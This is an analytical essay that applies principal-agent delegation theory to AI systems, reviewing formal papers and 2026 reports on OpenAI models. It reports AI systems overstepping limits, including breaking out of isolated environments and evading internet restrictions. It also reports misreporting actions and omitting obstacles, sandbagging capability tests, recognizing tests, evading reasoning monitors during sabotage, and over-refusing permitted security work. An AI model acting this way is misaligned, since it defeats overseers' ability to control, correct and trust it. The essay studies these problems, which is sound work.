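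The studies of statutes can't show whether discretion leads agencies to gain expertise. Epstein and O'Halloran argue that agencies have more reason to gather information than congressional committees do, because an agency's rulings take effect directly while the full chamber can alter a committee's bill. They predicted that Congress would delegate more on complex subjects partly for this reason, and it did. But Congress would do the same if agencies already had the experts and gained no expertise from discretion. Causation can also run the other way, since a legislature may give more freedom to an agency it thinks is competent. Mark Richardson's survey, which linked politicization to less investment in expertise, has a similar weakness.

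In a better test, discretion would vary for reasons unrelated to the agency's existing expertise. The differences that Huber and colleagues found between state legislatures suggest one such test. If two states have equal conflict between the branches, the one with better-paid legislators will leave its health agency less discretion. If discretion induces learning, officials in the state with lower-paid legislators should invest more in training and research over the following years. States that pay legislators well may also pay officials well, so the comparison would have to account for officials' pay. It would be more convincing if it followed the same states before and after a change in legislators' pay.

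## Formal results on delegating to a capable AI with different values

The agent in the spatial model need not be a person. An AI system that knows more about a disease than its user does, but has slightly different goals, poses the same problem as the EPA. Recent papers on AI drop two assumptions that suit officials better than machines. In these papers, the principal does not know the agent's bias, and she may delegate a wide range of decisions, including some she would never have faced herself.

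Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when a principal should let an AI make every decision and when only some. They compare three properties of the AI: how accurate its beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's, and its reach, meaning the options it has.

### Handing over every decision

Suppose first that the AI shares the principal's values, so that only its beliefs matter. She should then be willing to let it make every decision if and only if she totally trusts it. Herrmann and colleagues take this theorem from earlier work by Kevin Dorst and others. Total trust means that whenever she learns that the AI expects some quantity to be at least t, she expects it to be at least t too. For example, if she learned that the AI expected a treatment to add at least two years to a patient's life, she would expect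 at least two years as well.

An AI can earn total trust without being certain of anything. In one example, two states are equally likely, and the AI gives the true state a probability of 0.8 if it is the first and 0.9 if it is the second. If the principal must bet 1 on one of the states at even odds, her expected gain is 0 when she chooses the bet herself. The AI always bets on the true state, so she gains 1 by delegating.

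If an AI's values may differ from a person's, delegating every decision to it requires much more. Once she learned what the AI believed and wanted, she would have to agree with it whenever she preferred one option to another. Herrmann and colleagues call this near-perfect alignment. In the spatial model, an agent with any bias doesn't meet this condition. Suppose the EPA has a bias of 0.1 and must choose between a rule that always produces an outcome of 0 and one that always produces 0.1. Congress would choose the first without needing to know ω, and the EPA would choose the second. Congress would still let this EPA set a pollution limit, because its bias is below 0.29, but delegating every decision would also include choices like the one between these two rules.

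The theorem depends on how many kinds of decision might come up. Suppose the principal thinks there is an even chance of rain, and someone will offer her a bet that costs x and pays 1 if it rains. The AI shares her values and will estimate the chance of rain at either 0.6 or 0.4. She considers the AI badly underconfident, and thinks it always rains when the AI's estimate is 0.6 and never rains when the estimate is 0.4.

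She should let the AI decide, whatever x turns out to be. If x is 0.5, the AI accepts only winning bets, and she gains 0.25 on average instead of nothing. If x is 0.9, the AI refuses even when it puts the chance of rain at 0.6, although she would want to accept if she knew that estimate. But she would also have refused this bet on her own, so the disagreement doesn't leave her worse off.

The disagreement does make delegating worse for her if a bet can depend on the AI's opinion. Suppose the bet at 0.9 is off unless the AI puts the chance of rain at 0.6. She would now accept, since she expects to gain 0.1 half the time, but the AI still refuses, so delegating lowers her expected gain by 0.05. The proof of the theorem uses decisions of this kind, which apply only when the AI has particular beliefs and values. They are rare in practice, so the theorem is a stronger argument against giving an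 AI unlimited authority than against giving it a list of ordinary tasks.

### A box with an unknown payoff

The rain example involves different beliefs, but Herrmann and colleagues also give one with different values. A principal can choose whether to open a box that is equally likely to hold −5, 3 or 8. She gets whatever is inside, or nothing if she leaves it shut. Opening it yields 2 on average, so without help she opens it.

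An AI can first look into another box and rule out the value it sees there. If it sees 8, her box must hold −5 or 3, with an average of −1, so an AI with her values would leave her box shut. It would open her box after seeing 3 or −5. But this AI's values differ from hers by an unknown amount. Opening her box is equally likely to be worth 4 more or 3 less to the AI than to her.

| Who decides | When the box is opened | Principal's average payoff |
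|---|---|---|
| Principal alone | Always | 2.00 |
| AI with her values | Unless the AI saw 8 | 2.33 |
| AI that values opening at 4 more | Always | 2.00 |
| AI that values opening at 3 less | Only if the AI saw −5 | 1.83 |
| AI equally likely to be either of the last two | | 1.92 |

She should not delegate to the misaligned AI. When it is too eager to open the box, it ignores what it has seen and does no better than she would. When it is too reluctant, it passes up a gamble between −5 and 8 that she would want to take. (The paper prints a different total for the misaligned AI, which doesn't match its own state-by-state table, but the conclusion is the same.)

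A smaller difference in values would do no harm. If opening the box were worth 0.9 more to the AI than to her, the AI would still make the choice she wanted every time, and she would get 2.33. If opening it were worth 1.1 more, the AI would always open the box, and she would gain nothing from the AI's information.

If the same decision came up often, she could try both arrangements and compare the results. Herrmann and colleagues suggest this for low-stakes decisions but note that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

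### Reach

In the spatial model, the agent chooses from policies that the principal could have chosen herself, but a capable AI may have options that she lacks. Herrmann and colleagues show this with an AI that has exactly the principal's beliefs and values. She has access to three boxes, whose average contents are 2, 0 and −1.67. The AI has access to those three and two more, which average 2.5 and 5. Suppose the principal and the AI are each equally likely to face any box they have access to, and neither opens a box with a negative average. She then earns 0.67 on average, and the AI earns 1.90 for her. She would therefore do better to delegate even if the AI kept 1 for itself.

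Reach can also make delegating worse for the principal when the AI has perfect values. If the two extra boxes were both bad enough to leave shut, the AI's average would fall to 0.40. The principal would do better alone, even though the AI would make every choice as she would. Herrmann and colleagues give high-stakes automated negotiations as an example of a situation that an AI might get into and a person would not.

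A principal can limit an AI's reach directly. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) distinguishes an AI's capability (what it can do) from its authorization (what the principal permits it to do). Discretion in the spatial model, D, is a form of authorization.

### More misalignment with the same information

In the box example, a larger difference in values never helped the principal. Xu (2024) proves a general result of this kind in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*. In her model, the algorithm works for the principal, and the possible delegate is a person who knows something that the algorithm doesn't. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for instance, an algorithm gives each report of child maltreatment a risk score. The agency accepts the highest-scoring reports automatically and leaves the others to a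 social worker.

Suppose the agency wants to investigate if the chance of maltreatment is at least 50%. The social worker finds investigations burdensome and wants one only if the chance is at least 70%. The algorithm puts the chance at 60%, and what the social worker knows about the family is equally likely to raise it to 90% or lower it to 30%. In both cases, he and the agency would agree on whether to investigate. The agency makes the right decision 80% of the time if it delegates to him, compared with 60% if it relies on the algorithm alone. Xu proves that delegation is strictly better for the principal only if she would make the same decisions as the agent after seeing his information.

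If the social worker becomes more reluctant and requires a probability of 85% before he investigates, nothing changes. If he requires 95%, he would never investigate and would be right only 40% of the time, so the agency keeps the decision and is right 60% of the time. Making him more reluctant never makes the agency better off. Xu proves this for any change after which the two disagree over a wider range of probabilities that includes the old range.

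The proof applies equally to an AI with different values, because it doesn't require the delegate to be human. But it assumes that the delegate's information stays the same whatever its bias, so it doesn't cover cases in which bias makes an agent learn more.

But better information can make a biased delegate's decisions worse, as Anesi and Seidmann also found. Suppose the algorithm puts the chance of maltreatment at 80%. A social worker who knows nothing more will investigate and be right 80% of the time. If his information moves the chance to either 60% or 90%, he drops the case at 60%, where the agency would want to investigate, and he is right only 73% of the time. If it moves the chance to either 40% or 90%, he is right 84% of the time. The agency can avoid the loss in the 60%-or-90% case only if it is free to keep the decision.

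### An AI that may be hostile

Xu's principal knows exactly what the agent wants. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) instead considers a designer who doesn't know whether the AI wants what the designer wants or the opposite. The paper's main example is a risky medical treatment. A hospital gains 1 for each patient it treats correctly and loses 1 for each patient it treats by mistake. The hospital knows what share of patients need the treatment but not which ones.

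The hospital can let the AI see some attribute of each patient, such as the timing of irregular heartbeats. The AI reports how the attribute is related to the need for treatment, and the hospital treats any group in which at least half the patients seem to need it. A hostile AI can lie, but its report has to match the overall share of patients who need treatment, or the hospital would detect the lie.

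Suppose 25% of patients need treatment, and the attribute singles out 10% of them. The best a friendly AI can do is direct treatment to a group in which everyone needs it, for an average payoff of 0.10 per patient, while the worst a hostile AI can do is direct it to a group in which nobody does, for a payoff of −0.10. The hostile AI can't get the hospital to treat the other 90%, because that would require at least 45% of all patients to need treatment. The hospital can therefore control the AI's influence by choosing how small a group the attribute singles out, much as Congress controls an agency by choosing D.

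If the AI is hostile with probability h and the group makes up a share q of all patients, the hospital expects

(1 − h)q − hq = q(1 − 2h).

This rises with q if h is below one half and falls with q if h is above it. The hospital should therefore let the AI single out the full 25% or show it nothing. In the spatial model, where the bias is known, the best limit tightens gradually as the bias grows, but here the hospital ignores a growing risk of hostility until it reaches one half and then withdraws all discretion.

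The threshold depends on the stakes. If the harm to the hospital from a mistaken treatment were 3 instead of 1, the hospital should exclude the AI once the chance that the AI is hostile exceeds one in four.

If close to half of patients need treatment, a hostile AI has more room to lie, which adds an intermediate step. Suppose 40% of patients need treatment and the attribute singles out 40%. A hostile AI can claim that two-thirds of the remaining 60% need treatment when none of them do. The hospital would then treat all of that 60% and get −0.60, compared with 0.40 from a friendly AI. If the attribute singles out just under 20%, this lie no longer works, and the hospital gets about 0.20 from a friendly AI and −0.20 from a hostile one. The hospital should use the larger group if the chance of hostility is below one third, the smaller group if it is between one third and one half, and neither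 if it is above one half.

These payoffs assume that the attribute could be perfectly related to the need for treatment. Fudenberg and Liang also let the hospital choose an attribute that can prove a patient needs treatment but can't rule anyone out. Even a hostile AI then sends some of the treatment to patients who need it. If 25% of patients need treatment, the hospital can gain a little from the AI as long as the chance that the AI is hostile is below two thirds.

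### An AI with an unknown bias

Most worries about AI lie between perfect agreement and complete hostility, and Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment to later work. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, study it in the spatial model with a uniform state. The AI knows the state and its own bias, while the principal knows only how likely each bias is. If the bias is never negative and is not too large, her best limit is

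D = 1/2 − √(m² + v),

where m is the average bias and v is its variance. If she knows the bias, v is zero and the formula becomes 1/2 − b, as before. Uncertainty about the bias therefore reduces discretion in the same way as bias itself does.

| Bias of the AI | Best limit D | Principal's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 for certain | 0.25 | 0.042 |
| 0.10 or 0.40, equally likely | 0.21 | 0.047 |
| 0.40 for certain | 0.10 | 0.075 |
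| 0.25 or 0.55, equally likely | 0.07 | 0.070 |

The AI whose values are closest to the principal's on average may not be the best choice. Suppose one AI has a known bias of 0.2, and another is equally likely to have no bias or a bias of 0.32. The second AI's average bias is only 0.16, but the principal's loss is 0.033 with the second and 0.029 with the first, even when she sets the best limit on each AI's discretion. An ally principle for AI therefore has to account for how confident she is about an AI's values as well as her best guess about them.

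When the average bias is large, however, she can prefer the less predictable AI. With an average of 0.4, uncertainty about the bias tightens the limit but lowers her loss from 0.075 to 0.070. The limit is already so tight that a bias of 0.55 harms her only slightly more than a bias of 0.4, while a bias of 0.25 harms her much less.

Bergemann and colleagues use "interpretability" to mean low variance in the principal's beliefs about the AI's bias. They find that it is worth more when the AI is better aligned, because the principal then gives the AI more discretion. They compare a predictable AI with an unpredictable one that has the same average bias, which is different from learning the actual bias of a particular AI. Learning the actual bias before setting the limit would help the principal in both of the uncertain cases in the table, reducing her average loss from 0.047 to 0.042 in one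 and from 0.070 to 0.063 in the other.

She can't learn how biased the AI is by asking. She would give a tighter limit to an AI that admitted to a larger bias, so every AI would claim a small one. Bergemann and colleagues prove that, under the same conditions, no menu of limits does better than a single limit for all AIs.

### When bias depends on capability

A principal may learn something about an AI's values by testing what it can do. In another model, Bergemann and colleagues assume that an AI can hide abilities it has but can't fake abilities it lacks, and that its bias depends on how capable it is.

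Suppose the principal might have either a weak AI, which can't choose a policy above 0.3, or a strong one, which can choose any policy. If the weak AI has a bias of 0.4 and the strong one a bias of 0.1, she can test which one she has. She sets a limit of 0.1 for an AI that fails and 0.4 for an AI that passes. The strong AI has an incentive to pass and the weak one can't, so she does as well as if she had known the AI's bias.

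If the strong AI is the more biased one, she would like to set a tighter limit for it. But it could then fail the test on purpose to get the looser limit, which researchers call sandbagging. Her best option is to set the same limit of about 0.21 for both, so the test doesn't help her. The claim that a closer agent should get more discretion therefore holds in practice only if that agent can prove it is the closer one. Bergemann and colleagues show that, in general, testing is as good as knowing the AI's bias if bias falls with capability, and adds nothing to a single limit if bias rises with capability.

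### Rewards and prices

The models with limits on discretion rule out rewards for choosing well. But a developer can shape an AI's rewards in training, and Bergemann and colleagues point out that larger rewards need not cost money. In one of their models, a weak AI with its own bias chooses how to reward a strong AI. If the principal offers the weak AI the right set of reward schedules, she gets exactly the outcome she wants, whatever the two biases are. She would then have no reason to prefer an ally. This result requires that the weak AI can observe the strong one's bias, and that the strong one weighs the reward against its own aims exactly as the model assumes.

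Market prices might also restrain a misaligned AI. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms whose AI agents care partly about profit and partly about a task that the owners never wanted. When the agents divert computing capacity to that task, firms need fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful work more profitable, so the agents have less reason to divert more capacity. This restraint weakens if diversion also raises the risk of a loss that hits every firm, because the loss reduces profits but not what the agents gain from the unwanted task.

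## How far the agency models apply to AI systems

The agency models contain two arguments for giving an agent discretion. The first is that a principal should tolerate some drift to use what the agent knows. This requires an agent who knows more than she does, whose bias she can at least estimate, and who stays within the limits she sets. The second is that she should give him discretion so that he will learn. For this, the agent must also put his own effort into learning and value influence over policy, and in Gailmard and Patty's version he can leave for another job. Today's AI systems roughly fit the first argument, with some important exceptions, but fit the second poorly.

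### Whether the principal knows the bias

An AI system may depart from its user's wishes only because the user never managed to express them, whereas a biased EPA knows what Congress wants and prefers something else. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveler who asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may buy a nonrefundable ticket with a very long layover, which she would have ruled out if she had thought of it.

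Ellis and Huang ran an experiment to measure how well people convey what they want. Each of 267 Americans made 13 choices between lotteries, wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them later, and then made 13 new choices themselves. Ellis and Huang checked how many of the new choices the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 could predict from different kinds of information.

| What the AI agent saw | New choices it predicted correctly |
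|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from those 13 choices | 73% |

Two earlier choices worked as well as the written instructions, as long as the choices weren't easy. Claude's instructions did nearly as well as the choices themselves, so the problem was mostly that people wrote poor instructions. People also couldn't tell which agent represented them better, which makes the ally principle hard to follow. When one agent was more accurate than the other, 56% of people picked the better one, which is not significantly more than chance.

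The difference between 71% and 74% is small, and choosing between lotteries is simpler than most work people would give an AI agent. But misunderstanding can harm a principal as much as disagreement does. If an agent has bias b and misjudges her ideal point by a random amount with variance v, her loss from full delegation is b² + v. An agent with no bias that typically misses by 0.2 therefore causes her a loss of 0.04, the same as an official with a known bias of 0.2. She can reduce the agent's error by showing it more examples of her choices, but examples won't reduce the official's bias.

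A developer can also give a system the same task thousands of times, which Congress can't do with an agency. This helps only if the system behaves the same way outside the tests. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its developer will underestimate its bias. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, showed more signs of recognizing tests than September's GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's safety report, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

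### Influence without the formal decision

A company that buys an AI system also acquires a bias from the vendor. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, calls this "stacked delegation". The company can change its prompts and procedures, but it cannot see or renegotiate the values the vendor trained into the system.

Park applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to AI systems that advise managers. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers sign off on every decision. Suppose a manager wants an outcome of 0, and the possible outcomes are 0, 0.3 and 0.8. If the system lists only the last two, she chooses 0.3 and may believe the decision was hers.

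She could ask the system to reconsider, but its training may limit how far a prompt can move it. Park measures the movement with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the system recommends option B with probability p when the wording is neutral, the smallest shift that makes it indifferent between B and the alternative is

−½ ln[4p(1 − p)].

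The required shift is 0.51 when the system recommends B with probability p = 0.9. It is more than three times as large, 1.61, when p is 0.99.

Park tested models on 20 business decisions with two options each. Llama changed its recommendation much less readily after Meta's training than before it, even when the context gave a legitimate reason to change. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic were at least about as rigid. When Park asked models to rank stakeholders' interests, training changed whose interests came first instead of making the models neutral.

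The evidence about the commercial models is indirect because Park could not compare them with untrained versions. The experiments also measure what models recommend, not how often managers follow the recommendations. Some rigidity is useful because, as Park points out, the same training that makes a system less responsive to legitimate requests also stops it from recommending something dangerous.

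### Whether the system stays within its limits

In the spatial model, the agent never chooses a policy outside the range from −D to D, but AI systems have bypassed limits set for them. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, an agent in training got around restrictions on internet access and reached another company's chatbot. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and restarted it on October 1 without access to the live internet.

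OpenAI had already removed many of the connections through which its models might get online. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company's own test agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of the connections it kept. OpenAI responded by changing the environment instead of relying on the models to respect the limits. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that it still had to fix flaws that let agents escape the isolated machines they ran on.

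Late in September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model tended to exceed its authorization without checking back, and it sometimes described its actions inaccurately (Rai 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that anything to do with safety and alignment involves "a trade-off" and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

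Overstepping limits and misreporting are worse together than separately. In Gailmard's 2002 model, Congress could gain from an agency that sometimes overstepped its limits, as long as a penalty kept the breaches in check. The penalty works only if somebody notices the breach. A system that oversteps and then misreports what it did is therefore harder to correct, whether by a fine or more training.

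OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but it more often left known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI therefore accepted some degree of a fault similar to one that had counted against GPT-6.1. Because OpenAI compared the new model with GPT-6 Astra, the results don't show how much better it is than GPT-6.1.

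A smaller bias can also come with weaker oversight. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried this in 56% of tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could sometimes carry out sabotage without alerting the monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI can therefore be more confident that the model will stay within its limits, but less confident that it would detect a violation.

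### Who pays for the expertise

The developer has already paid for most of a model's expertise by the time a customer gives the model a task. This is closer to Holmström's problem, in which the agent is informed from the start, than to Gailmard and Patty's, because no one has to promise the model discretion in return for acquiring expertise.

An AI model can't leave for a better-paid job. When an experienced official quits, his expertise goes with him, but a developer that withdraws a model still has a copy. The nearest thing to quitting would be for a model to copy itself and run without permission, a danger that OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 covers. Tenure or higher pay wouldn't solve that security problem.

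A model still has to find things out during a task, by reading files or running tests, and it may do this badly. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* reports Jain as saying that GPT-6.1 had improved in one respect, by being less inclined to avoid tasks, a habit that resembles slack in an official. But a developer can train a model to investigate by rewarding it directly. Gailmard and Patty excluded this kind of bonus from their theory of the civil service, so their argument that neutral competence is impossible doesn't apply to a system that its developer can reward for learning. Training may still fail to produce neutrality, as Park's results suggest.

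Discretion can make an AI system better informed in a different way, through permissions that give it access to information. If the bias is 0.1, the variance of ω is 0.083, and access to more files raises the system's chance of learning ω from 50% to 90%, the principal's loss under full delegation falls from 0.052 to 0.018. She would get the same benefit from an official who learned more because he had more freedom, but with the system she doesn't have to make a credible promise. She may not even have to let the system do more. For example, OpenAI built an offline copy of parts of the web so that agents in training could read pages without being able to act on live sites.

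Some systems may still value influence and investigate harder when they have more of it. A system might exceed its authorized limits because it values freedom, or because training rewarded it for finishing tasks by any means. None of the cases here involves a model that learned less because it expected less discretion.

A developer can also change its agent much more easily than Congress can. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release and found that an early variant, with external filters off, rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated versions on November 6. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every such request. OpenAI could correct this one behavior quickly once someone had found it, but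 that doesn't show it can set a model's values however it likes.

The hold-up problem does arise for customers. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-6.2 is less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cybersecurity work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). A security firm that had spent months building its tools around the older model could lose part of that investment if it had to switch. So the customer, rather than the expert, may hesitate to invest.

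### Restricted access to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra less freedom in cybersecurity than GPT-5.6 Sol, although it described Astra as better aligned and the ally principle suggests that Astra should therefore have had more. In August 2026, while it was delaying Astra, the company offered approved security professionals GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of the older model trained to refuse less. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of requests involving attack techniques in OpenAI's internal test (Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026)). Astra's default version, released in September, could help with defensive work such as reviewing code but not with building attacks, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI planned to let a small group of testers use Astra's advanced capabilities first.

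The spatial model leaves out two reasons for this. One is that Astra could do more damage, which bias doesn't capture because it measures only what an agent wants. OpenAI had concluded that, with the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

The other reason is that the user may be the one with bad aims. OpenAI and the user are both principals, and a model that obeyed a criminal perfectly would be his ideal ally. OpenAI therefore trained Astra to be a poor ally to such people. When tested with attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes an access program in which what a model may do depends on who is using it. One tier covers defensive work, and another gives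 access to more specialized models for authorized attack research.

Tight limits also prevent useful work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates. OpenAI warned that Astra's monitors might sometimes stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

With GPT-6.2, OpenAI again tightened its limits, making the default restrictions stricter and planning to offer reduced refusals only to a smaller group of approved users. In an internal test on recently disclosed browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra got its own code to run in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. In this area, OpenAI's limits have followed what its models can do more closely than how well they behave.

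### Bounded tasks and errors at scale

The case for tolerating some misalignment is strongest when somebody can check the work and undo it. Herrmann and colleagues' condition of near-perfect alignment applies to handing over every decision, not to letting a system draft a spreadsheet. A user who can correct the draft loses little from a small bias, but would lose the system's help by refusing to use it. OpenAI similarly decided to release Astra because it judged that the safeguards reduce the risk of severe harm enough, not that the model is perfectly aligned.

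Critics doubt that the safeguards will keep working. Mowshowitz expects OpenAI's monitoring of its models' written reasoning to stop being useful in the cases that matter most. He also argues that similar scores on alignment tests are a bad sign, because the tests are becoming more misleading while the problem gets harder.

The number of users also matters. OpenAI told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity linked to its agents, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. Suppose 100 organizations each hire a different official, with independent biases that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2. Their errors largely cancel, so the average outcome is typically off by about 0.02. If all 100 instead use the same AI model, with a bias drawn from the same distribution, the average outcome is typically off by 0.2.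 Each organization faces the same risk in both cases, so none has a reason to consider the difference.

Rare disasters are a more serious problem for the comparison with agencies. With σ² at 0.083, delegating to a system with a bias of 0.1 reduces the principal's expected loss by about 0.073 per decision. If one decision in 10,000 caused an irreversible loss of 1,000, that would add 0.1 to her expected loss per decision, and she should not delegate. Testing may not rule out such a rate, because even 10,000 trials without a disaster would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a rate of up to about three in 10,000. A bounded task avoids this problem only if the bounds rule out the disaster, and OpenAI's models have repeatedly found ways around bounds that the company thought were secure.

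Some errors could also spread from one model to the next. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first publicly released OpenAI model to reach the company's "High" level for the ability to help improve AI systems. OpenAI's report warns that a model doing research could alter test results or introduce flaws into research software. The work might look ordinary and pass human review, then weaken the safety measures that OpenAI relies on for later models. Congress seldom faces this problem with agencies, because it rarely has to depend on an agency to design and test its own replacement.
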